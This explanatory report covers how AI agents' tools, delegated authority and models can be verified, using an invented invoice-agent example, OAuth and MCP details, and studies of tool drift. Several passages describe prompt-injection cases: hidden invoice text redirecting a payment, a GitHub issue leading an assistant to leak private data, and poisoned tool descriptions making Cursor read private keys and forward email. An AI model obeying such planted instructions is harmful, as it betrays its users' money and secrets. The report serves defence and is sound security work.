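# Verifying an AI agent's tools, delegated authority and model as well as its identity

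## Agents, tools, credentials and the cryptography used to check them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the program can call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents now work with email accounts, customer records and bank accounts on other people's systems, and those systems need a way to decide whether to accept an agent's request.

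A service usually decides whether to accept an agent's request by checking a credential, a piece of data that an issuer gives to the agent and that the agent presents with the request. A typical credential identifies the caller and lists the services it may use. It omits which model makes the agent's choices, which tools that model can call, and how far the principal's authority extends. Any of these can change while the credential remains valid. Engineers have proposed remedies such as signing lists of tools and using hardware to produce evidence of which software is running. Judging these remedies requires knowing how an agent's program calls a tool and what someone can conclude from a cryptographic check.

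### One request through an invoice agent

In an invented example, a firm has an invoice agent with three tools. `read_invoice` extracts the supplier, amount and bank account from a document, `lookup_supplier` fetches the supplier's record from the firm's books, and `draft_payment` places a payment order in the firm's banking system. The firm has declared the provider, name and version of the model the agent runs. The finance manager has authority to pay up to 5,000 euros and has delegated that authority to the agent. An outside software vendor runs the server that offers the tools.

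One morning the manager types an instruction to pay the new invoice from the paper supplier. The agent's program has already collected a description of each tool, roughly in this form:

```
name:         draft_payment
description:  Place a payment order in the banking system
inputs:       supplier number, bank account, amount in euros
```

The program places these descriptions and the manager's instruction in the model's context, the text the model receives as input. The model then produces a structured call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its inputs. The model executes nothing itself. The program sends the call to the server, which runs the function. The program then adds the result to the context so that the model can produce the next call. Here the first call goes to `read_invoice`, which returns an amount of 1,840 euros and an account number. The second goes to `lookup_supplier`,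 which returns the same account number from the firm's own books. Only the third, to `draft_payment`, moves money. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, take the moment of the call as their unit of analysis, because the model's plan has no effect outside the program until then.

The tool descriptions deserve more suspicion than they seem to. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that, inside the model, a tool definition and a user's message are both sequences of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Outside the model, the definitions fix which actions are possible, while the conversation determines which of them the model chooses. So whoever writes a tool's description, in the example the vendor, also writes part of the model's input.

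Most agents that need outside tools get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common set of rules for finding and calling tools on servers. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

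The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* divides the work between a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, which in the example is the invoice agent's own program. The host creates one client for each server to handle the traffic with it. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and expected inputs of each of its tools. The host merges the lists from all its servers into a single register and gives the register to the model. When the model produces a call, the host finds the right client, and that client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the inputs.

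A server's list of tools can change at any time, including halfway through a task. Before July 2026, a client and a server opened a session with a handshake. The current revision of the protocol has removed sessions, and each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. A client can therefore learn of a change in two ways. It can request the list again, and each list comes with a suggested lifetime, which is five minutes in the documentation's example. It can also subscribe to change notices if the server offers them. The overview describes these notices as "best effort", with no guarantee that each one arrives, and advises clients to keep requesting the list as well.

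Suppose the vendor adds a fourth tool, `update_supplier`, which can overwrite the bank account in a supplier's record. The host fetches the new list and passes the new description to the model, which can then propose calls to a function the firm never considered when it set up the agent. The agent's credential does not change. More subtly, the vendor could rewrite the code behind `draft_payment` but keep its name and description, which would leave the list unchanged too. A remote server sends the client descriptions and results but never the code. Servers may also attach annotations, which are hints about how a tool behaves, but the protocol's earlier specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), instructs clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server.

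### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the function that most proposals for agents use, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one. If a verifier keeps the hash of an invoice on Monday and computes the same hash from a file on Friday, it can conclude that the two files are identical, but the hash doesn't show who wrote them. Listing the same tools in a different order changes the hash, so designers put the data into a standard format before hashing it.

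A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the check succeeds, the verifier can conclude that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message. If someone later changes a limit of 5,000 euros in the message to 50,000, the check fails. A successful check doesn't show who used the private key, so signatures made by someone who stole it also pass.

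A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder, usually with an expiry date and sometimes with further terms. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, describes a certificate that would suit the invoice agent almost unchanged. The human principal signs a certificate that holds the agent's public key, the kinds of action the agent may take (such as payment), the largest sum it may transact on its own, a hash of the detailed policy and an expiry date. A verifier checks the principal's signature, the expiry date and whether the listed actions fall within the policy. In the invoice example, the finance manager would sign and the limit would be 5,000 euros.

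The scheme works only if the verifier already knows the manager's public key, and a bank has no reason to know it. A certificate chain solves this. The bank keeps a short list of root keys that it trusts. The owner of a root key signs a certificate for the firm, the firm signs one for the manager, and the manager signs one for the agent. In Zhou's version of the check, the verifier first confirms that the top issuer is on its list of roots. It then goes down the chain and tests each signature with the public key from the certificate above. The verifier stops and refuses if any test fails or if any certificate has been revoked by its issuer. If everything passes, the verifier can conclude that a chain of signed statements links a party it trusts to this agent's key.

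A valid certificate does not prove that the agent presenting it is the one it describes, because certificates are not secret and anyone can copy one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore calls for one check of the certificate's claims and another that the certificate belongs to the agent presenting it. The second check is usually a challenge in which the verifier sends a fresh random number and the agent returns it signed with its private key.

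A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true. Suppose the firm's IT department signs a certificate stating that the invoice agent runs a certain model and has three tools. The department may have been wrong about the model, or the vendor may have added `update_supplier` a week after the signing. The signature passes the check in both cases, because the check only establishes who signed which words. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note a similar limit of model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and intended use. A model card offers no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service is the one on the card. Signing the card would prove who issued it but would not provide that guarantee.

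The checks also depend on sound cryptography. Zhou's analysis makes the field's standard assumption that an attacker cannot forge signatures or find two files with the same hash. That assumption became less certain in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and stated that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. A few days earlier, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the US National Security Agency had told operators of classified and military networks to remove several older methods, including some widely used for signing software. The agency did not say that anyone had broken them. Both *AESP* and Zhou's basic design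 use Ed25519, a signature method that predates the new standards, and it is unclear from the public statements whether Ed25519 is affected. Zhou's framework lets an operator replace one signature method with another, which anyone building such a system now has good reason to want.

### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what the caller may do. The banking system authenticates the invoice agent by checking its certificate and its signature on a challenge. Even if both are valid, the system should refuse a request to pay 7,200 euros, because the manager's authority is limited to 5,000 euros.

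*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, separates authentication of the agent's software from authentication of the human user. The service also needs evidence that the user meant to delegate these particular permissions. They are commonly granted through an access token, a credential issued under the OAuth standard that lets its holder use a service within stated limits.

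Surapani and colleagues arrange the holders of authority in layers, with the human user at the top, followed by the operator who configures the agent, the main agent, any further agents it enlists, and the services behind the tools. The operator's rules and the user's rights can conflict in two ways. A firm operating an agent may forbid payments to new suppliers even though its finance manager asks for one, and it may connect a payroll tool that the manager has no right to use. An agent with a genuine token can therefore still make a call that nobody with the proper authority has approved.

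### Why an agent is harder to identify than a person

Systems that identify people rely on their bodies. Fingerprints and faces change slowly, a person can be in only one place at a time, and a passport attaches a name to that one body. Otsuka and colleagues look for equivalents in agents and find little that could reliably identify one. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, can copy them and run as many instances as the hardware allows. Behaviour is also a poor way to identify an agent, because the same input may produce different outputs on different runs. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) concludes that there is no sure way to pick out one agent among thousands with the same structure.

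A private key is of limited help in identifying an agent, because the key is data too and can be copied. If the firm starts a second copy of the invoice agent with the same key, both copies connect to the banking system as the same caller. The key does not show which copy placed an order, and the system may not detect that both have paid the same invoice. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to specific hardware. Many firms do not yet give each agent its own key. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

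Different parties also supply the parts of an agent. One company trains the model, another runs the tool server, and the firm writes the standing instructions. Each can change its part without asking the others. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares such an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one by one until none of the originals remain. An agent may receive new weights, then new instructions, then a new conversation, and there is no agreed point at which it becomes a different agent. Copies raise a similar puzzle, since an operator can copy the weights alone, the weights with the instructions, or the whole conversation so far.

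Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an action to the human responsible for it, from "thick" identification, which tells agents apart as agents, each with its own stable set of goals. They regard thick identification as far harder. A bank deciding on a payment order can mostly do without it. The bank needs to know whose authority is behind the order, and whether the model and tools are still the ones the firm approved. A verifier can check the model and tools individually, even where philosophers would disagree about the identity of the agent as a whole.

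## What an OAuth token proves about an agent and what it leaves open

An MCP server that restricts access usually checks an OAuth access token, which does not describe the agent's model or tools. OAuth lets an application obtain limited access to a protected service, either with the approval of the resource's owner or on the application's own behalf (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, 2026). The current version, OAuth 2.1, was still a draft in September. Not every tool server uses OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional and advises against its OAuth scheme for servers that run as local programs and communicate directly with the client.

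### A token for the invoice agent

Suppose the firm runs its own authorization server, which issues tokens, and the vendor's tool server accepts those tokens. In OAuth's terms, the invoice agent's program is the client.

The authorization server must first identify the client. The July revision of Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends the method described in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026). The client's identifier is a web address, from which the authorization server fetches a document listing the client's display name and the addresses where it can receive replies. The firm behind the client writes and hosts this document itself, so registration shows little beyond the client's control of a web address.

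To get the finance manager's consent, the agent's program opens the authorization server's page in a browser. The manager logs in, reads the list of permissions the program has requested and approves them. The server then sends the browser back to the program with a one-time code, which the program exchanges for a token in a direct request to the server. In that request the program authenticates itself with its own credentials, separately from the manager's login. It also sends a random value whose hash it sent at the start, so that someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it. This safeguard is called PKCE, and MCP requires clients to implement it, according to Sage IT's *What OAuth Model Does MCP Use*.

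The resulting token might contain these fields:

```
iss:        https://login.firm.example       (issuer)
client_id:  https://firm.example/invoices    (client)
sub:        finance-manager                  (user)
aud:        https://tools.vendor.example     (audience)
scope:      invoices:read suppliers:read payments:draft
exp:        10:15                            (expiry)
```

The program attaches the token to each tool call. The vendor's server checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time, and confirms that the token lists the server as its audience and that the scopes cover the call. Without the audience check, a dishonest server could take a token it had received and use it at another service. For the same reason, the vendor's server should not forward this token to the bank. It should obtain a separate one through token exchange.

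If every check passes, the vendor can conclude that the firm's authorization server allowed this client to use three scopes on the manager's behalf until 10:15. The token doesn't include the manager's 5,000-euro limit, because a scope is only a label. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the issuer add structured details, such as a maximum amount.

OAuth alone doesn't identify the logged-in user to the client. OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth, adds an ID token, a signed statement to the client that a particular user has authenticated. Workload identity systems identify running software. The main ones are SPIFFE, which many companies already use, and WIMSE, a set of drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Under SPIFFE, an issuer examines properties of a running process, such as the machine and cloud account it runs on, then gives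 it a short-lived certificate with a name like `spiffe://firm.example/invoice-agent`. The agent's program can use that certificate to authenticate itself when it redeems the authorization code.

*Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (Kalyanasundaram, 2026) notes that workload identity establishes which service is calling, but not on whose behalf it acts or with what consent. An agent therefore also needs an OAuth token. Otsuka and colleagues add that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". For example, a certificate can show that the invoice agent's process runs where the firm started it, even if the process sends its prompts to a different model from the one the firm declared.

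### How much good practice already fixes

Many agents run without even these protections. In *Back to the Future* (August 2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argue that many of the problems with agents' credentials are decades old. Users give agents their own passwords. Developers give agents keys that never expire, and leave copies of those keys in configuration files and logs. Administrators grant broad roles because narrow ones take longer to set up. Some firms then rely on a person to approve each step, but that person soon clicks "allow" without reading the request.

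If the finance manager had given the invoice agent her own banking password, the bank's records would show that she made every payment. The agent could also make any payment she can, and the firm could not cut it off without changing her password. OAuth solves these problems by giving the agent its own identifier and a narrow grant that the firm can withdraw.

Many OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens, which a thief can often use as easily as the owner. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares them to cash for this reason. Proof-of-possession tokens reduce the risk. Under the DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) standard, the client generates a key pair and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the token. For each request, the client signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time and a one-off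 identifier. The tool server checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the hash. Someone who copies the token from a log file can't produce the signed statement because they don't have the private key.

A DPoP statement does not cover the body of a request, where MCP puts the tool's inputs, including the amount of a payment. In September 2026 the IETF's OAuth working group discussed an alternative based on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe a version for workloads in which the signature also covers a hash of the body. If an intermediary changed 1,840 euros to 4,840, the signature check would fail. They also recommend transaction tokens inside a service. The vendor's server would exchange the agent's access token for a transaction token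 containing the details of this payment, which a component could not use for another payment or a larger sum.

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, deliberately define no new protocol. Their model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), combines SPIFFE, WIMSE, OAuth and a standard for sharing security alerts. Each agent gets one identifier and short-lived credentials, which the language model must never be able to access, so that malicious text cannot trick it into revealing them. If the manager approves a payment in the agent's own window, her click does not count as authorization until the authorization server issues a matching grant. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, a co-author of the draft writes that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." The draft was circulating by March 2026, and the IETF's WIMSE working group had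 adopted it by September.

That argument is persuasive for stolen keys, shared passwords and excessive permissions. These problems matter because many organisations still run their agents on shared keys. But good practice mostly ensures that the right software holds the right token, and the software can change afterwards. A commenter on the NIST post objected, "The agent changes tools mid-run. The key is still the same."

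### Four changes behind a valid token

Suppose the firm has followed all of this advice, and the invoice agent has a fifteen-minute token tied to its own key.

The vendor now adds the `update_supplier` tool. If the vendor's server requires a new scope for it, such as `suppliers:write`, the call fails until the manager consents, and OAuth has worked as intended. But the server could also accept the call under a scope the agent already has. The vendor decides which scopes open which tools, and the token doesn't record that decision. Otsuka and colleagues note that nothing maps OAuth scopes to an agent's capabilities. The agent could also acquire a tool elsewhere, such as a web browser on its own machine, and then nobody would check the token. To detect the added tool, a verifier would need a hash of the complete list of tools the firm approved, which the standard fields of an access token don't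 include. An issuer may add its own fields, but other parties would need to agree on what they mean.

Replacing the code behind `draft_payment` is harder to detect, because the tool's scope and list entry stay the same. A verifier would need a hash of the running code, which no standard token includes. An access token is also the wrong place for that hash, because it gives the vendor's server information about the agent. Here the firm needs evidence about the server. The server's web certificate would still be valid, since it attests to the server's address.

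If someone swaps the model, the verifier would need the model's name and version and a reason to believe them. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a field for this called `agent_model`. It is an individual draft that no working group has backed, and it does not cover tools or capabilities. The field gives the main model configured for the agent, but the platform that runs the agent may still send individual requests to other models. If the main model changes, the platform must supply fresh evidence before it gets another token, but McGuinness acknowledges that the authorization server cannot detect a platform that fails to do so. Tokens already issued keep the old model's name until they expire, and some renewals can copy it into new tokens. In the simplest arrangement, the platform vouches for itself, and McGuinness forbids services to treat the platform's statement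 as independently verified.

The AIMS draft suggests a partial remedy for these three changes. Before issuing or renewing an agent's credential, an issuer can examine the agent and its surroundings, including the agent's configuration and measurements of its software. Kasselman and colleagues call this posture assessment. If the issuer compared the agent's tool list with the approved one every fifteen minutes, it would notice `update_supplier` at the next renewal. But each organisation chooses its own checks and evidence format, so a bank that receives the credential cannot assume that anyone compared the tools. The draft also lets services subscribe to alerts and requires them to enforce a revocation without undue delay. Its examples of alerts include revoked sessions and suspected token theft, but not changed tools.

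For the fourth change, suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to read a large batch of invoices and passes it the token. A bearer token would still identify the usual client and user to the vendor's server, and the sub-agent could use it to draft payments as well as read invoices. A verifier would need a field for the acting party and a key tied to that party. Existing standards can supply both. A token obtained through token exchange can have an actor field, `act`, and DPoP prevents the sub-agent from using the original token unless it also has the first agent's key. It is less clear what identifier belongs in the actor field.

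### One program or one running copy

At the end of the month the firm might run forty copies of the invoice agent under one `client_id`. McGuinness describes this as normal for agent platforms, which register once and run many agents under that registration. If one copy malfunctions, the vendor can block all forty or none.

The OAuth and WIMSE working groups discussed the problem in a joint session at IETF 127 in late 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the discussion exposed an old ambiguity, as the standards community has often failed to specify whether a client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Workload identity has the same ambiguity. The WIMSE architecture, as summarised in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, defines a workload as software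 running for a specific purpose, which may have one instance or several.

*Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients* gives examples of instances, including a container that started 90 seconds ago with its own keys, the copy of an application on one person's laptop, and a sub-agent that another agent started for a narrower task. McGuinness would keep one `client_id` for the software and put a separate identifier for the running agent in the token. That identifier has to stay the same when the agent changes its keys, or a routine key change would look like a new agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a draft whose authors include engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, also gives each workload an identifier that the platform may never reassign.

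Flanagan doubts that every service needs such detail. Knowing which software is calling does little to help a service decide whether to allow the call, and a service can sometimes verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. She is more concerned about privacy, because services could combine their records of one agent's requests and learn what its user was trying to do. McGuinness recognises the same danger and recommends that an instance last no longer than its task or session. There is a strong case for naming the instance when an agent makes a payment, because the bank may have to trace an error to one copy. But even an exact identifier for that copy would not show that it had acquired a fourth tool.

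### Capabilities and context

Zhou traces these failures to a confusion between two kinds of change. An agent's capabilities, meaning its model, tools and permissions, determine what it can do, and Zhou assumes they change rarely. Its context, which includes the conversation, the user's instructions and its memories, changes at every turn. Zhou argues that any change to the capabilities should invalidate the agent's credential until a person or organisation approves the new set. Context changes too often for that, so the system should record it and allow it to be checked afterwards.

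The invoice agent would need a new approval if it gained `update_supplier`, but not if it received another invoice. Zhou applies the same test to BAID, an earlier scheme that ties an agent's identity to a cryptographic commitment to its program. Discovering new tools through MCP doesn't change the program, so the agent's BAID identity stays valid. Zhou's own scheme is designed so that a new memory doesn't affect the credential.

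Context weakens this distinction because it can change what an agent effectively does. Suppose an invoice contains a line in tiny print stating that the supplier has changed banks and the account in the firm's books is out of date. The model may act on this and call `draft_payment` with a criminal's account number. The model, tools and permissions are still those the firm approved, and the payment of 1,840 euros is within the limit. If the agent saves the new account number in its memory, it may repeat the mistake weeks later on a genuine invoice.

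Attacks of this kind work in practice. Kalyanasundaram describes a May 2025 demonstration in which security researchers placed instructions in a public issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site. An AI assistant connected through MCP read the issue and could be made to leak data from its user's private repositories, though its tools and credentials were unchanged. Zhou cites attacks recorded in the Nemotron-AIQ dataset, in which poisoned content succeeded in every trial against unprotected agents. Zhou's framework can trace such an attack afterwards but doesn't stop it.

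Surapani and colleagues describe the problem as one of authority. Text in an invoice carries no authority to order a payment, but it can cause one by influencing an agent that has that authority. They therefore propose recording where content came from and who delegated what to whom, and checking both records before each call. Both records matter for tools, because a service that an agent is authorized to read may return text written by an attacker.

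Some things also fit neither of Zhou's categories well. The firm's standing instructions, such as a rule against paying new suppliers without approval, change about as rarely as the tools and affect every payment. Otsuka and colleagues count them as part of the agent's identity, but Zhou's certificate has no field for them. Broad tools cause a different problem. If the firm gave the agent a tool that runs any database command, the list of capabilities would stay the same while the context determined almost everything the agent did.

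Even so, approving capabilities limits the harm that misleading context can cause. An agent with the three original tools might send one payment to the wrong account, but one that also has `update_supplier` could redirect every later payment to that supplier, including those the firm's staff make by hand. The practical value of Zhou's rule depends on tools changing rarely. If vendors alter their tools every few days, the manager will get a stream of approval requests, and Fisher and Galluzzo's warning about people who click "allow" without reading will apply to her too.

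## How often tools change after they are approved

In 2026, several researchers measured how often tools and their servers change, which determines how many approvals Zhou's rule would require. Their results range from 3% of servers in a month to more than half of servers, largely because they counted different kinds of change over different periods.

### Forms of capability drift

Capability drift occurs when added or altered tools change what an agent can do after it has received its credential. It takes at least five forms, shown here as they might affect the invoice agent.

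| Change | Example | Does the server's tool list change? |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The vendor adds `update_supplier` | Yes |
| Rewritten description | The text for `draft_payment` now tells the model to use the account number printed on the invoice | Yes |
| Replaced code | `draft_payment` starts sending a copy of each order to an outsider | No |
| Redirected endpoint | The server's published web address now leads to another company's machine | Not necessarily |
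| Changed dependency | `read_invoice` starts using a new version of the library that extracts text from documents | No |

A dependency is a software library that a tool's code uses. Developers often specify a range of acceptable versions for a dependency, and the installer picks one that fits. A server can therefore behave differently after it is reinstalled, even if its own version number hasn't changed. It can be just as hard to notice that a tool's code has been replaced, an attack Zhou calls "tool trojanization".

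Most drift is ordinary maintenance, but in a rug pull, a tool becomes malicious after users have approved it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) described an early version of this danger, in which a server shows a harmless tool description when the user approves it and a different one later. To demonstrate what a malicious description can do, the company's researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers. Its description included instructions for the model to read the user's private keys first and pass them in an extra input. The coding assistant Cursor followed these instructions, and its confirmation window hid the full input from the user. In another test, the adding tool's description included instructions to send all email to the attacker's address. The model did so, using an email tool from a different server that the user trusted.

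The invoice agent would face the same risk if the firm also connected it to another tool, such as a currency converter. The converter's owner could wait for approval and then rewrite its description to include an instruction to enter a particular bank account in `draft_payment`. Invariant Labs tested descriptions that were hostile from the start, but a model would receive a rewritten description in the same way. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists the rug pull as a separate threat and groups it with dependency tampering.

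### Changes in the public registry

The public MCP registry is a directory where anyone can publish a server under a name. Each entry contains a short description of the server and lists the software packages to install or the endpoint to contact, but it doesn't include the definitions of the server's tools.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the description, packages and endpoints of each version with those of the next. At least one of these had changed for 51.1% of the servers, and 40.6% had a silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the description or destination changed. The endpoints of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host while the servers kept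 their names in the registry. MCP does not notify existing clients of such a move.

These percentages leave out the majority of servers, which had published only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry. Most of the silent changes were edits to descriptions, which 36.4% of the multi-version servers had made. Kraishan's method counts every such edit as silent, so a corrected typo counts the same as a new purpose. The moved endpoints are more worrying, because whoever runs the new host receives the agent's requests. Kraishan expects that most of the 370 moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover.

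Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that has already changed. The median could also reflect publishers correcting mistakes in a new entry within hours. If a firm waited a week before approving a new server, many of those corrections would be made before its review.

Kraishan then tested whether unstable servers were also less secure, using a scanner to search the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. Most of the high-severity findings concerned servers open to network requests without proper authentication. Among the multi-version servers scanned, those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one.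 If one in ten stable servers had a finding, about one in four drifting servers would have one.

However, Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% of them to be real. Precision was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version but 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server. One person did all the labelling, so we don't know how often a second reviewer would have agreed. The odds ratio uses the scanner's uncorrected findings and doesn't adjust for the size of the code, although Kraishan found in a separate analysis that larger projects had more findings. Kraishan doesn't claim that drift causes weaknesses. The simplest explanation is that careless projects have more of both, in which case a firm that can't inspect the code could use frequent changes to an entry as an easily checked warning sign.

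### Which servers change most

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) estimated a monthly rate of change, which a census of versions does not give. It used 120 dated copies of the same registry, made between 30 April and 28 July 2026 and covering 19,099 servers. Bharti computed one hash for each server's whole entry and another for its description, then looked for hashes that changed.

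Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed. Of the servers that Bharti could follow for long enough, 75.2% did not change in 89 days. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. About a quarter of the servers therefore changed, compared with 21% of the whole registry in Kraishan's census. The two results are closer than the headline figures suggest, although the studies compared different fields and periods.

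The concentration of changes makes it easy to overestimate how fast a review goes out of date. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If every server were equally likely to change each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

```
1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 0.358
```

or about 36%, three times the share that Bharti observed. The calculation fails because many of the daily changes come from the same servers. A firm whose vendor is in the quiet majority might go months without needing to approve anything, while a firm with one of the busiest vendors could face a new request every few days.

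Re-auditing only the 5% of servers that changed most in the past would miss most of the servers that change later. Bharti ranked servers by their changes in an earlier period and found that the top 5% included about 27% of the known servers whose entries later changed, and about 20% of those whose descriptions did. Past behaviour did help to predict a change. In one comparison, a server that had rewritten its description before had a 13.8% chance of doing so again, against 2.8% for the others. But only 5% of servers had any earlier rewrite to rank them by. About half of the servers that later changed their descriptions were new arrivals with no history, and new servers change more often than old ones.

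Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry. The hash rule would trigger about 39 checks a day across all servers, and a weekly sweep would add about 2,700. Bharti's own scanner shows why both matter. Of its 18,543 stored judgments, 747 referred to descriptions that publishers had replaced. Roughly half of those were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. An approval could also be out of date from the start if the finance manager reads last week's tool list.

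The registry description is a blurb of at most 100 characters about the whole server. Bharti's data do not include the descriptions of individual tools that the model reads, but the blurbs give indirect evidence of new tools. The blurbs for 861 servers stated the number of tools, which publishers raised 248 times and lowered 17 times. One server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. These are the publishers' own counts, but they suggest that the invoice agent's vendor would be more likely to add a tool than to remove one.

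### Changes in the tools themselves

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined tool definitions directly by running 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages. By the latest version, publishers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the original release and withdrawn another 22.1%, more than half in total. The most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. These shares cover each server's whole history, which may be weeks or more than a year, so they can't be compared with Bharti's monthly rates.

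Even a well-meant change can make an agent fail. Liu and colleagues had language models edit the code of 123 servers to imitate real updates, then tested agents on the old and new versions. Task-completion scores fell by 13.7% with GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since replaced by newer models. In one task, an update added minimum and maximum price inputs to a train-ticket search. The agent set both to zero and found no trains. A similar update to `lookup_supplier` could stop the invoice agent from finding the supplier's bank account in the firm's books, and the agent might then rely on the account number in the invoice.

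A tool can also change its answers while its definition stays the same. In *ProbeID*, which proposes recognising tools by their responses, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this on 16 published servers with 59 read-only tools. They pinned each server to an exact version and recorded the tools' responses to a set of inputs, then sent the same inputs eleven more times over the next eleven weeks. Some tools give varying answers even within a few minutes, so the researchers counted a change only if it exceeded the variation seen on the first day.

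By that standard 7 of the 59 tools changed, although every server still reported its original version:

- Three tools reported the weather or air quality, so new answers were what users wanted.
- One tool recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. On a scale from 0 for identical responses to 1 for completely different ones, it moved from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55. Two other tools on the same server stayed at 0. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the online service behind the tool but couldn't identify its cause.
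- Three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same pinned versions. The servers relied on a library for checking inputs, and the permitted range spanned two major versions of that library. After the reinstallation, the tools' error messages had a different form.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of this. Only the last three tools are known to have run different code, and the visible effect was trivial. The servers are also a poor basis for estimating how often tools change in general, because the researchers chose them partly for their publishers' reputation and number of downloads. Ten of the tools returned an error on every test, so changes in their normal behavior could have gone unnoticed.

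The reinstalled servers still show a weakness in pinning. If the firm pins the vendor's server at version 2.3, the installer may fetch different libraries on Friday than it did on Monday. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that the security company Corelight, like Chen and colleagues, found pinned servers silently pulling in new dependencies in its tests. Pinning the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries use, would close this gap for software that the firm installs itself. It would not help with a remote server, because the vendor controls the installation.

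### The postmark-mcp package

One well-documented malicious update involved the npm package `postmark-mcp`. Postmark, which sends email for businesses, publishes the code of an MCP server that lets agents use its service. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark copied that code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. Postmark states that it had no involvement and had not published its server on npm before the incident.

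According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as users expected. The only change in version 1.0.16 was a line of code that added the developer's address to every outgoing email as a hidden recipient. The agent still called the same tool with the same inputs, and the email still reached its intended recipient. Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed, and the company's researchers then found the line. When they contacted the developer, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed kept forwarding email.

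The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) shows that the package was in a public database of malicious software by 26 September. The attack therefore ran for up to nine days before that public warning. The package was harmless for two days, whereas Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Users probably trusted the package more for Postmark's name and working code than for its track record. The extent of the damage is uncertain. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, while The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total.

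A hostile update can also come from a genuine publisher if attackers get into its software. In September 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported that two packages from MemOS, an open-source system that gives AI agents a memory, had begun to install programs that stole developers' secrets, such as passwords and keys. Checking that a package comes from its real publisher would have exposed `postmark-mcp`, but it might not have helped users of MemOS.

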